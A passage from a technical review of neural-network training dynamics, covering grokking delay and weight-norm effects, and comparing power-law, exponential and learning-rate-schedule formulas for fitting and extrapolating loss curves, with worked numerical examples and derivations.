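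They also limit the claim to networks in which the norm sets the scale of the output. An attention model without LayerNorm also followed an exponential law, with an exponent of about 15, twice that of the fully connected network. With LayerNorm, the total norm at grokking varied with the amount of data and the learning rate. Only the norm of the output weights, which come after the last normalisation, stayed nearly constant. On sparse parity, the norm at grokking changed with the amount of data, and weaker weight decay could reproduce the effect of a high clamp.

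*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the important variable is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. If normalisation makes a network's output independent of the weight norm, the norm can affect training only through the effective learning rate. For optimisers such as Adam, this rate is $\eta/\|\theta\|$, so halving the norm has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with added normalisation, rescaling its weights to a fixed norm during training. They could make it grok at any point in training by raising the learning rate.

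Truong and colleagues reply that an eightfold change in the learning rate altered their clamped grokking times only about twofold. In the table above, the factor ranges from 1.7 at the two highest norms to 3.2 at $\rho=1$. Comparing two networks in the table gives a stronger argument. The one with $\rho=1.15$ and $\eta=0.008$ had almost six times the effective learning rate of the one with $\rho=0.85$ and $\eta=0.001$, yet it took more than five times as long to grok. The effective learning rate therefore can't explain the clamp results in this network, which has no normalisation, but it remains a plausible explanation for networks with normalisation. Repeating the May freeze with a learning rate 2.2 times as high would test this, because the frozen network would then have the effective learning rate that an unmodified one has when it groks.

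The extra delay in the clamp experiment could also come from the network's larger output instead of the norm itself. The fully connected network multiplies its input by three weight matrices in turn, so its output grows roughly as the cube of the weight norm. Raising $\rho$ from 0.85 to 1.15 makes the output about 2.5 times as large. Kumar and colleagues had already lengthened the delay by increasing the output scale, which makes a network lazier. Holding the norm at $\rho=1.15$ while dividing the output by a constant would separate the two effects. If the extra delay disappeared, the norm would matter only because it sets the output scale.

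## Power laws, exponentials and other formulas for loss curves

A formula for the grokking delay predicts one number per run. Researchers who train large models more often want to predict the whole loss curve, and they usually do this by fitting a formula that doesn't model the training dynamics. Several such formulas can fit the recorded losses about equally well but give very different forecasts for a run ten times as long.

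### Training time and dataset size

"Learning curve" can mean performance plotted over the course of one training run, which is the kind of curve discussed so far, or test performance plotted against the number of training examples, where each point comes from a newly trained model. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use the term in the second sense and call the first kind a training curve.

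Their review finds that curves over dataset size often resemble a power law or an exponential, but that no single formula fits them all. Some models get worse with more data. For example, suppose a linear regression has 100 independent Gaussian inputs, true weights of norm 1, and label noise of variance 0.1. If we use the smallest weights that fit the data as well as possible, the expected test error above the noise is 0.60 with 50 examples, 1.10 with 90 and 0.10 with 200. Near 100 examples, the model can only just fit the noisy labels, and it needs large, erratic weights to do so. Neither a decaying power law nor a decaying exponential can fit this peak.

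The two kinds of curve are less distinct in language-model training, because each step usually uses new text, so training time and the amount of data grow together. The curves still differ because the learning rate normally falls during a run. It is still fairly high halfway through a 100,000-step run, but already low at the end of a separate 50,000-step run. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) show in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* that a formula fitted to the final losses of complete runs therefore gives biased predictions for the middle of a run.

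### Three common formulas

The simplest two candidates each have three constants:

$$L = L_\infty + At^{-\alpha} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = L_\infty + Ae^{-\lambda t}.$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that remains after unlimited training. The exponential removes a fixed fraction of the loss above $L_\infty$ with each step, whereas the power law does so with each doubling of the training time. With $\alpha=0.3$, each doubling removes about 19%, so each step removes a smaller fraction than the one before.

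A broken power law changes its exponent partway through. With one break, it is

$$L = L_\infty + At^{-c_0}\left(1+\left(\frac{t}{t_b}\right)^{c_1/f}\right)^{-f}.$$

If we plot the loss above the floor on logarithmic axes, the slope changes from $-c_0$ to $-(c_0+c_1)$ around time $t_b$, and a smaller $f$ makes the change sharper. Each further break adds three constants. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, prove that with enough breaks, a formula of this type can approximate any continuous positive curve over a bounded range. So if a formula has many breaks, we can test it only by its predictions outside the fitted range.

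### Averages of exponentials

Psychologists had a similar dispute about how the time people take to do a task falls with practice. For decades the accepted formula was a power law. Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) challenged this in *The Power Law Repealed* by fitting both a power law and an exponential to data from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged dataset. Averaging biased the comparison towards the power law.

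A short calculation shows how averaging can do this. Suppose each learner's remaining error is exactly $e^{-\lambda t}$, and the rates $\lambda$ vary between learners according to a gamma distribution with shape $k$ and scale $\theta$:

$$p(\lambda) = \frac{\lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}.$$

The average error is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}p(\lambda)\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1}e^{-\lambda(t+1/\theta)}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(k)}{(t+1/\theta)^k} = (1+\theta t)^{-k}.$$

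At late times this is a power law with exponent $k$, even though no individual learner follows one. The fast learners finish early, so the average increasingly reflects the slow ones. With $k=\theta=1$, the average error at $t=9$ is 10%, while the median learner's is only 0.2%. If every learner followed $1/(1+t)$, the average curve would be the same, but each learner's error at $t=9$ would be 10%. Individual curves can therefore distinguish these two populations when the average curve cannot.

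Even in a single run, a neural network's loss is an average of this kind, because it combines many examples and many modes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, analyse a model with fixed features whose modes have rates $\lambda_j=j^{-b}$, with $b>1$. Each mode's error decays exponentially. If the targets also follow a suitable power law, the sum over $M$ modes falls roughly as $t^{-s}$, where $s$ describes how easy the task is for the model. This lasts until $t$ is about $M^b$, or about 32,000 for $M=1{,}000$ and $b=1.5$, after which only the slowest modes remain and the decay becomes exponential.

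The staggered S-curves of separate skills can also add up to a power law, so recording a network's loss on separate modes, skills or tokens is the equivalent of testing people individually.

### The floor, the fitted range and the exponent

Even when a power law with a floor is the correct formula, its exponent can be hard to estimate because a change in the floor can largely compensate for a change in the exponent. Suppose the true curve is $L=2+2t^{-0.3}$, with $t$ in thousands of steps, and a researcher records it from $t=25$ to $t=100$. If the researcher assumes a floor and fits a power law through the two endpoints, the exponent is 0.07 for a floor of 0, 0.20 for 1.7, 0.30 for 2 and 0.45 for 2.2. The exponent rises with the floor because the same drop in loss is a larger fraction of the loss above the floor. Between the endpoints, all four curves stay within about 0.01 of the true loss.

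Different formulas can come even closer. These three agree to within about 0.006, or roughly 0.2% of the loss, throughout the recorded range:

$$2+2t^{-0.3}, \qquad 3.464\,t^{-0.071}, \qquad 2.446+0.562\,e^{-0.0234t}.$$

| $t$ (thousands of steps) | Power law with floor | Power law without floor | Exponential with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.761 | 2.756 | 2.759 |
| 50 | 2.618 | 2.624 | 2.620 |
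| 100 | 2.502 | 2.498 | 2.500 |
| 300 | 2.361 | 2.310 | 2.447 |
| 1,000 | 2.252 | 2.121 | 2.446 |
| 10,000 | 2.126 | 1.801 | 2.446 |

The exponential predicts no useful improvement from training beyond 300,000 steps, while the power law without a floor predicts that the loss will eventually fall well below 2. With very little noise, a researcher could reject the two wrong formulas within the recorded range, because their errors are systematic. But formulas for real loss curves are only approximations, and researchers usually accept errors of this size.

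The fitted exponent also depends on where the fit starts. On logarithmic axes, the curve $(1+\theta t)^{-k}$ has slope $-k\theta t/(1+\theta t)$, which is half its final value at $\theta t=1$ and 90% of it at $\theta t=9$. A fit that includes too much early training therefore underestimates the exponent. Researchers often leave out the beginning for such reasons. For example, *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* omits the first billion tokens when it fits power laws to transformers trained on CIFAR-5M, a set of small generated images.

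The same paper offers a way to check the floor by comparing models of different sizes, which provides evidence that a single loss curve can't. Suppose the loss is the sum of a floor, a power of training time and a power of model size, and each model trains for the length that makes best use of its computing budget. If we subtract the floor from each curve and then divide by the curve's final value, all sizes should follow one curve. Transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters did, but their curves no longer matched when the value subtracted was far from the estimated floor.

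### How the learning rate shapes the curve

The curve these transformers share depends on the learning-rate schedule, and for most schedules it is not a power law. Lowering the learning rate makes the loss drop quickly, probably because smaller steps reduce the random jitter that small batches cause. A formula for the whole curve therefore has to include the schedule, and researchers have proposed several such formulas.

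Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, use

$$L(s) = L_0 + AS_1^{-\alpha} - CS_2,$$

$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^s\eta_i, \qquad S_2 = \sum_{i=1}^s\sum_{k=1}^i(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k},$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$. The first sum measures how far training has progressed. The second rewards reductions in the learning rate after a delay. If the rate drops once by $\Delta$, then $x$ steps later $S_2$ is $\Delta(1-\lambda^x)/(1-\lambda)$, so the benefit approaches its limit exponentially. Tissue and colleagues fixed $\lambda=0.999$, which makes the delay about 1,000 steps, and fitted the other four constants. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reuses the second sum with $\lambda=0.996$, or a delay of about 250 steps, so this constant does not carry over between settings.

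Luo and colleagues replace the exponential response with a power law:

$$L(t) = L_0 + A(S_1+S_W)^{-\alpha} - B\sum_{k=1}^t(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\left[1-\left(C\eta_k^{-\gamma}S_k+1\right)^{-\beta}\right].$$

Here $S_W$ is the sum of learning rates during the initial warm-up, and $S_k$ is the sum from step $k$ to the present. The formula has seven fitted constants and came from experiments in which the learning rate dropped once. In one of these, the rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00009 after 8,000 steps. The best exponential and power-law fits give almost the same loss reduction 3,000 steps after the drop (0.079 and 0.081, respectively), but they differ after 300 steps (0.075 and 0.060) and when extended to 30,000 (0.079 and 0.095). The measured reduction kept growing slowly, which the exponential could not match. As in the dispute over practice curves, the exponential has a single rate, while the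 power law may reflect a mixture of rates.

The *Scaling Collapse* formula starts from a reference run with a constant learning rate. If $\tau$ is the sum of learning rates so far, the loss under a new schedule is

$$L'(\tau) \approx L(\tau) + \alpha\,\bigl[\eta'(\tau)-\eta(\tau)\bigr]\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma'(\tau),$$

where primes mark the new run and $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma'$ is the total variance of its gradient noise, adjusted for the optimiser. Here $\alpha$ is a multiplier, not an exponent. It is the only fitted constant, the 0.21 that worked for the CIFAR-5M transformers across schedules. But the formula needs a complete reference curve and noise measurements from the run it describes, so having only one constant doesn't make it the cheapest to use.

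| Formula | Fitted constants | Response to a sudden drop in learning rate | Error on unseen schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue and colleagues | 4, with $\lambda$ fixed | exponential | about 0.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | 7 | power law | 0.12–0.19% |
| Noise formula | 1, plus a reference run and measured noise | immediate | shown only in plots |

These errors come from different experiments, but Luo and colleagues also compared the first two formulas on the same data. They fitted both to three runs for each of three model sizes, from 25 million to 400 million parameters, and tested them on runs with other schedules, some three times as long. The formula from Tissue and colleagues had errors of 0.14–0.25%, and the power-law response was slightly more accurate at every size.

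Expressing the errors as a percentage of the total loss makes both formulas look better than they are, because the floor makes up most of that loss. In absolute terms, the average errors were 0.004–0.005 for the power-law response and 0.005–0.007 for the exponential one. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by only about 0.001. Luo and colleagues then used their formula to search for a better schedule. In real training runs, the schedule they found reached a loss more than 0.02 lower than the widely used cosine schedule did. The prediction errors are therefore not negligible, but they are small enough that the formulas can be used to detect useful differences between schedules.

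The search for a schedule also exposed a flaw in the exponential version. Luo and colleagues prove that its optimal schedule is degenerate. Tissue and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to a 594-million-parameter model. With those constants and a peak learning rate of 0.0002, the predicted final loss of a 60,000-step run is lowest if the rate stays at its peak until about 4,300 steps before the end and then drops to zero. The formula predicts that the loss will fall by a further 0.08 in those last steps, although the weights cannot change when the learning rate is zero.

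Tissue and colleagues noticed this problem and tried multiplying each term of $S_2$ by a small power of the current learning rate. The fitted exponent was close to zero, and the fit barely changed. Raising $S_2$ itself to a power hardly helped either. The original formula had predicted the loss on unseen schedules to within about 0.2%, but their data contained too little training at very low learning rates to determine which version was right.

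The noise formula assumes that the noise and the learning rate change slowly, so it predicts that the loss responds at once when the learning rate drops. Luo and colleagues found that the loss instead falls gradually after an abrupt drop in the learning rate. Testing all three formulas on the same abrupt drops, to several different learning rates, would be more informative than another comparison on smooth schedules.

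### Extrapolating equally flexible formulas

Caballero and colleagues compared formulas on a wider range of data, in which model size, dataset size and training time varied together. They fitted each formula to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones. Their own formula combines broken power laws with terms for overfitting, limits on the worst possible performance, and settings such as the learning rate. It extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks.

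On some tasks, the new formula fit much better than a simple sum of power laws with a floor. For the loss of transformers trained at a constant learning rate, its typical error was about 0.8%, compared with 7% for the sum. On the data behind the Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known formula for the final loss of language models, the errors were 0.4% and 1.7%. A simpler broken power law did almost as well on that data, with an error of about 0.4%.

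Some of the competing formulas were simplified versions of the new one. With enough breaks, each of these can approximate the same curves as the full formula, so the full formula's advantage can't come from being able to represent more curves. Caballero and colleagues attribute it to the constraints they built in, such as how the loss approaches its floor when only one resource is scarce. The fitted data alone do not determine what happens outside their range, so extrapolation also depends on a formula's built-in assumptions. Accurate extrapolation is evidence that those assumptions describe the curve correctly.

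No formula can reliably predict a break that has not yet affected the data. In the broken power law above, setting $c_1=0.5$ and $f=0.1$ makes the break sharp. It then lowers the part of the loss above the floor by only one part in a million at a tenth of the break time, and by 0.3% at half the break time. With $f=0.5$, the break is gradual and already lowers this part of the loss by about 5% at a tenth of the break time. Caballero and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating nearly noise-free data from a sparse parity task. Their formula could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it.

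### From a successful formula to a mechanism

If a formula predicts unseen runs well, its constants carry over to runs of that kind, so it can help someone plan a long training run. Accurate prediction is weaker evidence for a mechanism. The schedule formulas predict well, for example, but do not explain why the loss responds to the learning rate with a delay. Tissue and colleagues suspected Adam's running averages, but the delay stayed the same when they changed how quickly the average of past squared gradients decays, and they could not identify the cause.

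Luo and colleagues show how a response close to their power law could arise on a quadratic loss. Suppose that the number of directions with curvature $h$ is proportional to $h^{-\nu}$, and that the gradient noise in those directions has variance proportional to $h^{-\rho}e^{-rh}$. After a drop in the learning rate, the excess noise in each direction decays exponentially at a rate proportional to $h$. If there is no upper limit on the curvature, averaging over directions gives exactly the gamma integral above, and the loss follows a power law with exponent

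$$\beta = 1-\nu-\rho.$$

The fitted exponent $\beta$ therefore determines only the sum $\nu+\rho$. Luo and colleagues found that $\beta=0.4$ worked well in their experiments with a single drop. That value fits $\nu=0.6$ and $\rho=0$, where the noise does not favour flat directions, but also $\nu=\rho=0.3$, where it does. The other exponent, $\alpha$, does not separate $\nu$ from $\rho$, because it equals $2-\nu-\kappa$, where $\kappa$ describes how far the initial weights are from the optimum in each direction. The derivation also has no counterpart to $\gamma$, the constant that makes the response depend on the new learning rate. Luo and colleagues suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the curvature, which cannot happen on a quadratic loss.

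The fixed-feature model of Li and colleagues leads to nearly the same formula. If label noise dominates, each drop in the learning rate reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $1-(1+x)^{-(1-1/b)}$, where $x$ is the sum of learning rates since the drop. Li and colleagues also used their formula to fit and predict the loss curves of language models with 100 million to a billion parameters. This doesn't show that the models' features stayed fixed, since the formula describes only the loss. The formula also doesn't determine which learning rate matters. *Puro-2B* (2026) applies the formula from Luo and colleagues to either the optimiser's nominal learning rate or the effective rate for one group of weights.

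The noise formula is somewhat stronger evidence for its mechanism, because the theory predicts that the constant $\alpha$ should be 1/4 on a quadratic loss with slowly changing noise. The fitted values were 0.21 for transformers and 0.26 for fully connected networks on a regression task. However, the full derivation contains a second term for how the schedule changes the noise. Including it sometimes made the fit worse and made the best value of $\alpha$ vary more between schedules. If the mechanism were complete, the more exact formula should have fitted at least as well.

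Measuring the curvature and the gradient noise in the same directions during training would give $\nu$ and $\rho$ separately. If their sum did not match the fitted $\beta$, the quadratic explanation would be wrong for that network, even if the formula predicted its loss accurately.
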